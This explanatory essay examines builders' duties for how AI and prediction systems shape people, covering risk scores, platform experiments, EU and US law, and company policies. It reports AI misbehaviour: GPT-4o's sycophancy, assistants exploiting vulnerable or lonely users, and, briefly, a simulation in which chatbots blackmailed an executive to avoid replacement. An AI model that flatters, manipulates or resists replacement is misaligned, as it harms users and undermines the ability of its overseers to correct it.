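A second argument is that people who can see a danger that others can't should warn them or remove it, and builders can see effects that users can't. *Social Prediction*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gives the example of a site that orders videos by predicted watch time. A viewer of such a site sees only a list, while the builders know the rule behind it and have records of what all the viewers did next.

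However, builders don't always see the effects. OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o partly because none of its release tests measured sycophancy. If only actual knowledge created a duty, builders could avoid the duty by not looking. The argument is better if it covers what builders could find out with reasonable effort, and it then supports a duty to investigate. In *Performative Paternalism*, Ortmann (2025) similarly argues that scientists misrepresent what they study if they have reason to expect a forecast to change people's behaviour but carry on as though it won't.

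Builders may bear somewhat less responsibility for effects on users who choose freely. An adult who stays up watching chess videos has made her own decision, and that carries some weight if she knows how the site works and could easily use another. But this reasoning doesn't apply to Tyler, who didn't choose to have a computer score him, or to most people who apply for a loan. Even willing users consent only to what they understand, and the argument from foresight concerns effects they can't see. Telling them helps, but the experiments with "Sponsored" labels and warnings about flattery suggest that people can read a disclosure and still be almost as easy to influence. A builder who knows this can't meet their responsibility with a warning alone.

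A weaker argument is that people who profit from an activity are responsible for the harm it does to others, and builders profit from their systems. At most, this supports making builders compensate the people harmed. It doesn't explain who should have prevented the harm, and it doesn't single out builders, since a shop that uses an assistant profits too. It also excuses builders who make no money. *When AI Moves Downstream*, by Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, discusses an open-source project for making deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people. Making the software free doesn't reduce the harm a deepfake does. Profit matters more as a reason for suspicion, because a company that earns more when people stay longer has a motive to avoid finding out why they stay.

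The last argument is that builders should repair a system's faults because only they can change how it behaves. "Only" is too strong, since a hospital can stop using a model and a court can tell judges to ignore a score. If a builder publishes the model itself for anyone to download and adapt, those who adapt it become builders too, and the original builder can't recall the copies. Grodzinsky and colleagues think this loss of control increases the original builder's responsibility. That is plausible for duties before release, because a mistake that nobody can undo calls for more care beforehand.

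Grodzinsky and colleagues think a software maker's responsibility depends partly on the software's purpose. They think the maker of a compiler, which turns code into instructions a computer can run, has little responsibility for the programs people write with it. The maker of software that matches DNA samples has more, because the purpose is narrow and the data are sensitive. AI is general-purpose like a compiler, and some builders argue that its effects are therefore up to whoever uses it. But by Grodzinsky and colleagues' other criteria, such as risk and the choice of training data, AI developers share responsibility for later uses.

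A chatbot also differs from a compiler in that its builders can test for tendencies that appear in many conversations, even though they can't foresee each one. An assistant with a tendency to flatter will flatter the café owner, the jealous husband and the student with a weak essay. Its builder is well placed to deal with that tendency, but a company that turns the assistant into a marriage counsellor is responsible for that choice.

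Others say that a rival would build the system anyway, but a builder can still cause harm that a rival would otherwise have caused. Grodzinsky and colleagues report that developers on the deepfake project, interviewed by David Widder and his colleagues, saw their own part as insignificant because other people or projects would replace them. If that is true, stopping might make little difference to the outcome. King and Mertens give the example of a careless bonfire that starts a forest fire shortly before lightning would have started one. The bonfire still caused the fire, though they allow that its owner may be less to blame. The excuse would also clear everybody in an industry of identical firms, since each could point to the others. And it applies only to the decision to build a system, since a builder can measure what its own system does to people whether or not it has rivals.

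### Mistaking influence for discovery

The arguments so far would apply to the makers of any powerful product, such as a car. Another argument is specific to models of people:

1. Builders judge and improve a behaviour model by comparing its output with what people do.
2. What people do is partly an effect of the model, or of its earlier versions.
3. Unless someone separates this effect from everything else, a good fit could mean that the model has learned about people or that it has changed them.
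4. Builders usually control the records and releases that anyone would need to separate the two.
5. People who rely on evidence that they helped to produce should find out how far they produced it, and shouldn't present it as independent until they have.

Builders should therefore measure their systems' influence on people before they treat a good fit as a discovery about those people.

Some physical instruments disturb what they measure. A cold thermometer cools a small cup of tea, for example, and a careful physicist works out by how much. Checking for such effects is therefore an ordinary duty in science. When the subject is a person, it is also a moral duty, because being measured can leave them worse off.

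King and Mertens call it a "process mistake" to treat something as independent of one's own activity when it isn't. Suppose the higher interest that follows from a poor credit score bankrupts a borrower. If asked to justify the bankruptcy, the credit agency can reply that it only made a prediction, and the lender can reply that it only responded to the risk. Both may be sincere, but neither has considered that together they helped create the risk. A company that knows this and still claims to be merely predicting is doing something worse, which King and Mertens call "agency laundering".

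The way companies organise work sometimes makes the mistake more likely. King and Mertens quote a *Harvard Business Review* article that advises firms to separate their statisticians from the managers who use the predictions. In its example, analysts at an industrial company built models to forecast staff shortages and gave managers a simple screen showing the staff they would need and what to do about it. This is convenient for the managers, but they don't know the model's assumptions, and the analysts don't see what managers do with the predictions.

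Risk scores show how a builder can go wrong with entirely accurate records. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen imagine that, by a statistical fluke, courts have been especially likely to jail defendants with blue hair, and that prison makes people more likely to reoffend. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants with blue hair and 1,000 without:

| | Blue hair | Other hair |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend after prison | 50% | 50% |
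| Would reoffend after probation | 30% | 30% |
| Jailed before the tool | 80% | 20% |
| Reoffended before the tool | 46% | 34% |
| Jailed once judges follow the tool | 100% | 0% |
| Reoffend once judges follow the tool | 50% | 30% |

Although hair colour has no effect of its own, a tool trained on the old records will correctly associate blue hair with a reoffending rate 12 percentage points higher. If judges then jail everyone with blue hair and nobody else, the gap grows to 20 points. After the builder retrains the tool, its expected squared error falls from 0.236 to 0.230. Courts still jail 1,000 people and 800 still reoffend, so the tool has become more accurate without preventing any crime.

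The old records could also reveal the mistake, because they showed that hair colour made no difference among people sent to prison or among those on probation. Once judges follow the tool, no blue-haired defendant gets probation and nobody else goes to prison, so the new records don't allow a comparison of hair colours within either group. A builder who keeps only recent data would have no reason to suspect anything, because a self-fulfilling prediction produces no error to investigate.

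It is uncertain how much of this happens in real courts. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen offer a proof of concept and don't identify a real defendant who became a criminal because of a score. They cite surveys and other studies in which judges use risk scores, though often to give low-risk defendants milder sentences, and in which many judges depart from the tools' recommendations. They also cite studies in which people who went to prison reoffended more than similar people who didn't. But judges may have noticed differences between these people that the researchers couldn't, so the comparisons probably don't perfectly isolate the effect of prison.

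The evidence that builders have neglected the question is stronger. COMPAS drew heavily on a British reconviction score from 1998 whose creators said it did not account for any effect of the sentence. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen knew of no risk tool that accounted for such effects.

They propose that tools give conditional predictions, such as the chance that a defendant will reoffend after prison and the chance after probation. In the example, a judge would see 50 and 30 per cent for every defendant, whatever their hair. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen's 2023 draft required tools to predict only behaviour that doesn't depend on the prediction. The published version is better, because a tool that followed the stricter rule would give everyone 30 per cent, and the judge wouldn't learn that prison raises the risk to 50. Conditional predictions are hard to get right, for the same reason that the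 effect of prison is hard to measure. But where courts allocate cases to judges at random, researchers can estimate that effect by comparing defendants who were assigned a severe judge with those who were assigned a lenient one.

The argument doesn't apply to a model like Centaur, whose participants never saw its predictions. It matters less when something besides people's behaviour can expose a mistake, as a pension fund's returns can. It also applies to people who aren't builders. A teacher who expects little of a pupil, teaches that pupil less and then marks the pupil's work is relying on evidence the teacher helped to produce. She should bear that in mind too, but her mistake affects thirty pupils, while a company can build the same mistake into a product and sell it to many schools by citing its accuracy.

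More importantly, the argument doesn't imply that the influence is harmful. A builder who mistakes influence for discovery may have changed people for the better. The argument gives builders a duty to investigate their influence and to be honest about what the evidence supports. A duty to prevent harm also requires the premises about power and foresight. The arguments work best together, because a builder who has never measured its influence can't excuse itself by saying that it knew of no harm. It also can't point to the model's accuracy, because a model can perform well after deployment and still harm patients, as van Amsterdam and colleagues showed for medicine.

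### Many hands

In the Loomis case, a company designed the score, officials put it in a report, a judge relied on it and a higher court approved. When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to find anyone who is clearly responsible for it, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The company could say that the judge decided, and the judge could say that the score was only one factor. The trial court said it would have imposed the same sentence without considering the scores. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen reply that one also has to ask what the court would have done if the scores had been different.

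The judge's responsibility doesn't reduce the company's, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided between them. If two lifeguards both ignore a drowning swimmer, each had a full duty to help. For duties about future conduct, the number of people involved is mainly a reason to decide in advance who will check what.

King and Mertens argue that self-fulfilling predictions cause a deeper difficulty than the problem of many hands. In an ordinary case, such as a bridge collapse, investigators can trace each engineer's work. In a process mistake, everyone may have done their task as they understood it, without thinking it included producing the outcome. Assigning tasks more clearly won't help if no task includes looking for the system's own influence. Someone needs to have that job, and for the reasons in the previous argument, it should usually be the builder.

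Grodzinsky and colleagues also discuss a milder form of responsibility. The philosopher Trystan Goetze suggests that developers can be answerable for harm done with their software without being directly to blame, much as parents are for what their children do. In March 2023 a bug in an open-source library let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we feel awful about this" and attributed the problem to the library. Grodzinsky and colleagues read this as expressing regret without accepting responsibility. They accept that a developer sometimes owes only regret, but think more is owed if the developer failed to anticipate and reduce risks before release.

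### Is it paternalistic to correct influence?

A builder who tries to correct a system's influence on people is also influencing them. Suppose the builders of a video site find that its ranking has given viewers a taste for angry videos, and start showing them calmer ones. The builders have decided what would be good for viewers without asking them.

Ortmann defines paternalism as making decisions for other people, without their consent, supposedly to make them better off. Scientists who use a model to change behaviour can commit four wrongs:

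- hiding what they are doing, by presenting an attempt to change behaviour as a simple forecast
- taking on a role that nobody has given them
- misrepresenting the thing they are modelling
- imposing an outcome that people reasonably disagree about

In a dispute over COVID-19 models, Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard argued that influencing behaviour is never a legitimate purpose for a model. In their view, scientists should estimate the costs and benefits of a policy and leave the decision to others. Publishing an unlikely worst case to frighten people into staying at home would take that decision away from them.

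Experts sometimes set out to change how people behave. A doctor who tells a patient that exercise will help him live longer is deliberately trying to change what the patient does. Governments hire economists to design auctions that get bidders to behave in certain ways. Ortmann points out that this influence is open and that the people who exert it have a recognised role, so the four wrongs don't arise.

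Cases where nobody has such a role are harder. Scientists have proposed several ways to stay neutral, and Ortmann finds fault with each. They could include the public's reaction in the model, but choosing that model still leads to one outcome and not another. They could ignore their own views about which outcome is better, but then they would also have to ignore harm they can foresee. They could stick to conditional forecasts, such as "if 10 per cent of customers withdraw their money, the bank will fail". But publishing that forecast might make customers so nervous that withdrawals by 5 per cent would be enough to make the bank fail.

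Ortmann concludes that neutrality is sometimes impossible. Once a model is affecting people, scientists can keep it, withdraw it or replace it. Each option affects people, and scientists can rarely get everyone's consent. Since they have to choose one, at least one must be justifiable, even though it is paternalistic. The main example is a standard model of climate policy in which every country gains by continuing to emit. If governments believe the model and therefore don't cooperate, their belief helps make it true. Ortmann thinks scientists who know this are allowed to switch to another model that fits the evidence equally well.

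This argument convincingly answers people who think that doing nothing is neutral. But it justifies less than the term "performative paternalism" might suggest, because having to choose doesn't make every choice acceptable. Ortmann also sets aside telling people what is going on, partly because a summary for policymakers has little room to explain it. Software has more room, so the video site could tell viewers what it has found and let them choose between rankings, which would leave it much less to decide on their behalf.

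Builders can also correct their records without trying to change people's preferences. The site could stop counting the extra clicks that a video gets from being at the top of the page. This would change what people see next, so it isn't perfectly neutral, but the builders don't need an opinion on whether anyone should watch angry videos. Measuring the system's influence requires even less of an opinion. Paternalism is therefore a weak objection to the duties to investigate and disclose, and a much stronger one to a private company deciding what its users should want.

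### How the duties divide

In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) argue that systems whose predictions shape the world place "novel responsibilities" on developers, deployers, regulators and policymakers. "Novel" may overstate it, since checking one's instruments is an old duty, but they are right that it doesn't fall on one group alone. A deployer here is an organisation that puts a system to use, such as a hospital or a court. The duties that survive the objections divide roughly according to what each party can find out and change:

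| Who | What they are placed to do | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Builders | Examine the logs, vary the system and retrain it | Measure its influence, disclose what they find, and fix harm they could foresee |
| Deployers | Decide what follows from a prediction | Check the effects in their own setting, and report them to the builder |
| Professional users, such as judges | Act on a prediction about someone else | Ask what their own decision will do to that person |
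| Ordinary users | Decide how far to rely on a system | Take care when their use affects others |
| States | Set rules for all competitors | Give outsiders access, and settle disputes about which outcomes to aim for |

People like Tyler, who are scored without being asked, have claims on everyone else in this scheme but no duties. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen want defendants and their lawyers to be able to question a score and to challenge a sentence if the prediction behind it may have been self-fulfilling.

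These roles can overlap. A video site that builds and deploys its own recommender has both sets of duties and can't pass either to a customer. A hospital that retrains a model it bought on its own patients' data becomes a builder of the new version. A small firm that adapts a larger company's model can test how its own product affects customers, but it can't examine the original training data, so it depends on the larger company to disclose what it knows.

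High standards could do harm if they kept useful tools off the market. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen don't want to ban risk scores just because builders can't explain all their effects. A judge who privately decides that a young man looks dangerous can also make her own prediction come true, and her reasoning is harder to examine than a tool is. A tool with a known and modest influence may therefore be better than no tool. For the same reason, builders should have to investigate more when the stakes are higher, as they are for a prison sentence compared with a list of films.

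Some of these duties are hard for a company to carry out alone. If a site gives up a ranking that keeps people watching, its viewers may move to a rival that hasn't. A rule that binds all the sites removes that disadvantage, which is one reason states have duties of their own. Elected governments also have a better claim than companies to decide which changes in people to encourage. But a government that deploys these systems itself has a stake in that decision. In Wisconsin the state prosecuted Loomis, its officials supplied the scores and its courts approved their use, so a check on those scores would need to come from someone independent of both the state and the company.

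## What should builders do, and what does the law require?

Builders can act on a duty to measure their influence at every stage of a system's life, from collecting data to letting outsiders examine the logs. Trials directly support some of the practices below, while the case for others rests on what went wrong without them.

### Before release

Builders first have to decide which behavioural data to collect, and whether to ask the people who produce it. Mary Gray's *A Human Rights Framework for AI Research Worthy of Public Trust* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024) presents ASL Citizen as a model. The signers in this collection of about 84,000 American Sign Language videos gave informed consent and could withdraw their data at any time. A company can't easily discuss a research project with hundreds of millions of chatbot users, but it can ask them for permission to train on their conversations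 separately from its general terms of service.

A builder can also collect less personal data. In the British persuasion trials, personal details added less than half a point to AI models' persuasiveness on a 100-point scale, so an honest assistant probably loses little without them. But a record of what the system showed or recommended each time is worth keeping, because without it nobody can later separate a user's taste from the system's influence.

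Before release, builders can also write down how they expect users to adapt. For Ruth's companion app, the forecast might be that fewer than 5 per cent of users will give up an evening a week with friends within three months. The builders would commit to pausing the release if more do. No trial described so far tests whether such forecasts prevent harm, and many will be wrong. But self-fulfilling predictions are hard to catch because the results match them, and a written forecast of how users will change gives the team something else to check the results against.

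The case for testing a system's influence before release is much stronger, because researchers have shown that such tests work. Anthropic's trial with data analysts needed only 50 people. A builder could run a similar trial for each major version, with paid participants who know they are in a study. The test should record both what people do and what they think, since the two did not match in the petition trials. It should also include simulated users who seem gullible or dependent, because standard tests missed the harm that Williams and colleagues' assistant did to such users.

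### During and after release

A staged release can catch problems that laboratory tests miss, provided some users stay on the old version for comparison. Suppose harmful replies occur in one conversation in 1,300, the rate at which Anthropic found signs of distorted beliefs. A builder would need about 3,900 conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case. It would need about 31,000 conversations with each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the new one had doubled the rate. A service with ten million conversations a day could collect that many in a day from 1 per cent of its users, though the comparison also depends on recognising harmful replies reliably. OpenAI noticed that its April 2025 update to GPT-4o was sycophantic only after all users had received it.

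There is strong evidence against training on approval or time spent, but little evidence for any particular replacement. Builders can reward accuracy where there are facts to check. They can also ask for ratings later, when Tom has found out about the second year's rent and can properly judge the advice on his café. A later rating wouldn't reveal the problem with Ruth's app, though, because by then the app would have changed what she likes. Whatever builders choose, they should keep at least one measure out of training so that their checks don't share the training's faults, as OpenAI's checks probably did with GPT-4o.

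Monitoring vulnerable users is harder to do safely. To protect lonely people, a company has to notice that they are lonely, and Nora's shopping assistant used the same knowledge to sell her a handbag. The company can reduce this risk by keeping a detector's results away from its sales, ranking and training systems. Detectors also make mistakes. Suppose one user in 1,000 is in danger, and a detector flags 90 per cent of those users and 1 per cent of everyone else. Among a million users, it flags 900 who are in danger and 9,990 who aren't. A flag should therefore lead to something mild, such as a gentler reply and a helpline number, not a call to the police.

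Finally, outsiders need data from the company, since only the company knows when it retrained a system and on what. Privacy is a serious obstacle to sharing that data. Gray recalls that in 2006 AOL published 20 million searches by more than 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of the users within days. Letting vetted researchers study the data on a company's secure computers is better than publishing it.

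### Experiments on people who haven't agreed

Several of these practices are experiments on users, and testing influence this way means influencing some of them. Two cases show how much the details of such experiments matter.

For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some posts from the news feeds of 689,003 users. In one group, each post with positive words had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being hidden, depending on the user. A second group saw fewer negative posts, and comparison groups had posts hidden at random. For every ten thousand words they wrote, people who saw fewer positive posts used about ten fewer positive words and four more negative ones. These effects are tiny, and because the researchers only counted words, the effects may partly reflect people matching the tone of their feed rather than a change in mood.

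A Facebook researcher and two co-authors from Cornell University published the study in 2014, treating users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell's ethics board had decided that the project fell outside its remit because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. After an outcry, the journal's editor responded in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014). She defended the decision to publish but worried that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of consent and opting out. Facebook was not obliged to follow those principles because it is a private company.

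The second experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes someone's mind, they award it a "delta". Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies, although the forum's rules forbid AI comments. They described the work in an anonymous abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies, another model picked the best, and a researcher checked it before it went up. Some replies drew on the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from their last 100 posts and comments.

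The AI replies won deltas 17 per cent of the time without personal information and 18 per cent with it. A model trained to imitate the forum's successful comments won them 9 per cent of the time, and human comments 3 per cent. The comparison with people is imperfect because nobody assigned the human comments at random, and the researchers discarded more than half of their 1,061 posts, which users had later deleted. The comparison between the AI versions is more reliable, and it suggests that profiling people without their knowledge, perhaps the most intrusive part of the study, barely increased the replies' success.

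The accounts also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* found that the researchers falsely told the profiling model that users had given informed consent. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and obey the platform's rules. The researchers didn't follow this advice, which wasn't binding.

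| | Facebook | Zurich |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | A feed that the company already ranked | A forum that banned AI comments |
| What researchers did | Hid some of friends' posts | Posted AI arguments, some under false identities |
| Consent | Acceptance of a data policy | None |
| Ethics review | The university board declined jurisdiction | The committee gave advice, which the researchers ignored |
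| Main result | One positive word fewer per thousand | Deltas for 9 to 18 per cent of AI replies |
| Aftermath | Publication, then an editor's expression of concern | A formal warning, banned accounts, legal demands from Reddit and no publication |

Facebook's defenders reasonably argue that a company is free to change its ranking for everybody without asking, so it seems odd to object when it changes the ranking for some people and measures the result. Yarkoni, in *In defense of In Defense of Facebook*, saw one benefit in the outcry: it taught people how routinely companies experiment on them. If publishing such results brings only outrage, companies have a reason to keep experimenting and stop publishing.

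But this argument supports telling users more. *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* attributes the Facebook dispute more to the unequal positions of scientists and subjects than to the effects of the research. The argument also doesn't justify the Zurich study, whose researchers brought a new influence into a community that had forbidden it, rather than varying something users would have met anyway. The damage went beyond the people they persuaded. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people.

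The Zurich researchers said disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. They were right that paid volunteers who know they are in a study may behave differently from people arguing on a forum. But people can agree to take part without knowing which version of the study they will get. In the trial that compared AI models with champion debaters, participants knew they were in a study but not whether their partner was human. The forum's moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them first. They also said OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without involving any users.

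Builders can therefore avoid most of the dilemma by recruiting a panel of users who agree in advance to small, unannounced changes over a year, explaining each change afterwards, and giving an independent committee the power to stop an experiment. The bioethicist Samia Hurst argues in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that participants have to be told about the risks even when they are low. Removing an influence, as the trial that blocked ChatGPT did, is easier to defend than adding one. A volunteer panel won't represent people who refuse to join, and they may include those at greatest risk. A company could still study those people by comparing versions that it has good reason to think are equally safe, as long as it tells users that it does this and lets them opt out.

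### European law

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which aren't binding, break the main ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Someone sells, supplies or uses the AI system in the EU.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
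- These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The resulting behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Breaking either ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

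A technique can count as "purposefully" manipulative even if nobody intended it to manipulate people. The guidelines give the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because people rate them well, as happened in Williams and colleagues' experiment. The guidelines also describe a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and might contribute to suicidal behaviour. A provider that has taken suitable precautions has some protection if the manipulation is incidental.

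The requirement of significant harm excludes many cases. Nora's assistant exploited her loneliness, but spending £400 on a handbag she can afford probably isn't significant harm, and loneliness isn't obviously a "social or economic situation". If Ruth's app sounds hurt to keep her at home, it is more likely than Nora's assistant to fall under the ban. The guidelines state that psychological harm can build up slowly, and treat lasting harm as more serious. But a regulator would need to show a plausible causal link between the app's technique and the harm, so it would face the same difficulties as the researchers who study companion apps.

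Enforcement has barely begun. According to the European Commission's *Report on the need to review the list of prohibited AI practices* (2026), the rules for enforcing the bans applied only from 2 August 2026, and in May member states were still choosing the responsible authorities. The Commission thought existing law already covered the most harmful companion chatbots and addictive designs, and promised to monitor both. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. The law also postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, which include credit scoring.

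Builders of the most advanced general-purpose models have further duties. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet them. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow the code must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. If a risk is unacceptable, they have to reduce it. On manipulation, the code mainly covers large-scale distortion of beliefs or behaviour and influence on people who make high-stakes decisions, so it is poorly suited to harms such as making millions of users slightly lonelier.

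The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, comes closer to addressing the feedback loop. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their design and algorithms, including serious harm to people's mental well-being, and take steps to reduce those risks. Article 40 lets vetted researchers request internal data to study them. The data could include the results of a company's own experiments, but the article doesn't entitle outsiders to run new ones.

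On 31 August 2026 the Commission extended these duties to ChatGPT, which it classified as a very large online search engine. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), OpenAI had reported 159.1 million monthly users in the EU and has until the end of December to comply. The classification matters because the Act's rules on manipulative interface design and on protecting minors apply to "online platforms", a separate category. OpenAI must still consider minors in its risk assessment of ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions to be settled only as the Commission supervises the service.

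### American law

In the United States, states have legislated first, and their laws focus on companion chatbots. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires companies to refer users who show signs of suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and to remind users at least every three hours of continued use that they aren't talking to a person. California's Senate Bill 243, in effect since January 2026, also requires a plan for responding to suicidal users. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must suggest a break every three hours. People harmed by violations of the California law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

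The plans for suicidal users address a specific and serious danger. The reminders are less promising, because labels and warnings did little to change people's behaviour in the trials with sponsored books and flattering chatbots. An earlier draft of the California bill would also have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, which slot machines use to keep people playing. Legislators removed that restriction, so companies must interrupt long sessions but may still train a chatbot to prolong them.

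Some plaintiffs have raised the broader question of whether a chatbot's design made it a defective product. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, who had become intensely attached to one of its characters, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 the judge declined to rule at that stage that those words were speech, and let most of the claims go ahead, including claims about the app's design. Later that year, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others.

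Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the app caused the boy's death. The early ruling still matters to builders because it let a family argue that choices such as making a character seem human were design faults. Under the new state laws, a claimant can also point to a missing safeguard, which is far easier to prove than how a chatbot affected someone's mind.

### What the companies promise

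The largest developers' policies differ in approach. Anthropic writes its rules mainly as a description of how Claude should behave. The constitution it published in January 2026 says Claude should influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should treat this as a warning sign. Emotional reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Claude can support someone who relies on it emotionally, while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

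In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities covered by its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The manipulation threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. The framework gives the company a reason to run trials like Akbulut and colleagues' nine studies, but Ruth's evenings fall far below the threshold.

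OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from the capabilities that its Preparedness Framework tracks in April 2025, and left the problem to its rules for model behaviour and its restrictions on political uses. That October, however, it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. It estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it then reported.

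Anthropic's reflection test is the most useful of these for ordinary users, but it is hard to check, and a system can change what people would endorse. OpenAI's tests are easier to check because a model either passes or fails. A written rule alone guarantees little, since OpenAI's rules already prohibited sycophancy when it released the flattering GPT-4o. All three companies have signed the EU's code of practice, so OpenAI has agreed to assess harmful manipulation in Europe even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion.

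### Keeping human weaknesses out of the training data

A more radical proposal is to stop models from learning how to manipulate people. In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, law professor Skladany (2025) wants lawmakers to ban behavioural economics and neuroscience research from training data, including findings on anchoring, loss aversion, herd behaviour and how the wording of a choice affects decisions. He argues that filtering a chatbot's output can't catch everything, so limits on its training data would add a layer of safety.

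Models don't seem to need this research to manipulate people. Skladany opens with a simulation by Anthropic in which chatbots threatened to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being replaced. A model could learn from novels that people fear exposure. Williams and colleagues' assistant learned from users' ratings whom to exploit, and a shop's AI assistant can learn from sales records when lonely customers buy. In the political trials, giving people many facts worked better than appealing to their moral values. Removing textbooks on bias would not prevent any of these kinds of influence.

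The ban would do great harm to science. Psych-101, the dataset used to train Centaur, consists of experiments on how people choose, learn and make mistakes, which is much of what the ban would remove. An assistant without this knowledge also couldn't warn a customer that a countdown clock is a sales trick, or help a doctor explain a risk without frightening a patient. Lawmakers could spare research models like Centaur by applying the ban only to consumer products, but that wouldn't help the customer or the doctor.

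Licences are a milder way to separate research from misuse. The builders of a behaviour model could let anyone use it to study groups but forbid targeting individuals. They could then sue a company that broke the licence, but the licence wouldn't stop a fraudster who had already downloaded the model. If they keep the model on their own servers, they can refuse suspicious requests, but independent criticism becomes harder. Because anyone can download Centaur, Namazova and colleagues could let it play games on its own and discover where it stopped behaving like a person. In the EU, the AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover the practices the Act bans.

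Restricting records of particular people would do more good than restricting general knowledge about human behavior. The knowledge that lonely people buy more late at night is useful to psychologists, charities and shops. A log showing that a user named Nora is lonely tonight, and which message worked on her last time, is of little use to science without her consent, but very useful to someone who wants to exploit her. Lawmakers could forbid companies to use such logs to choose messages by their predicted effect on the person, while leaving general research, such as studies of anchoring, in the training data.
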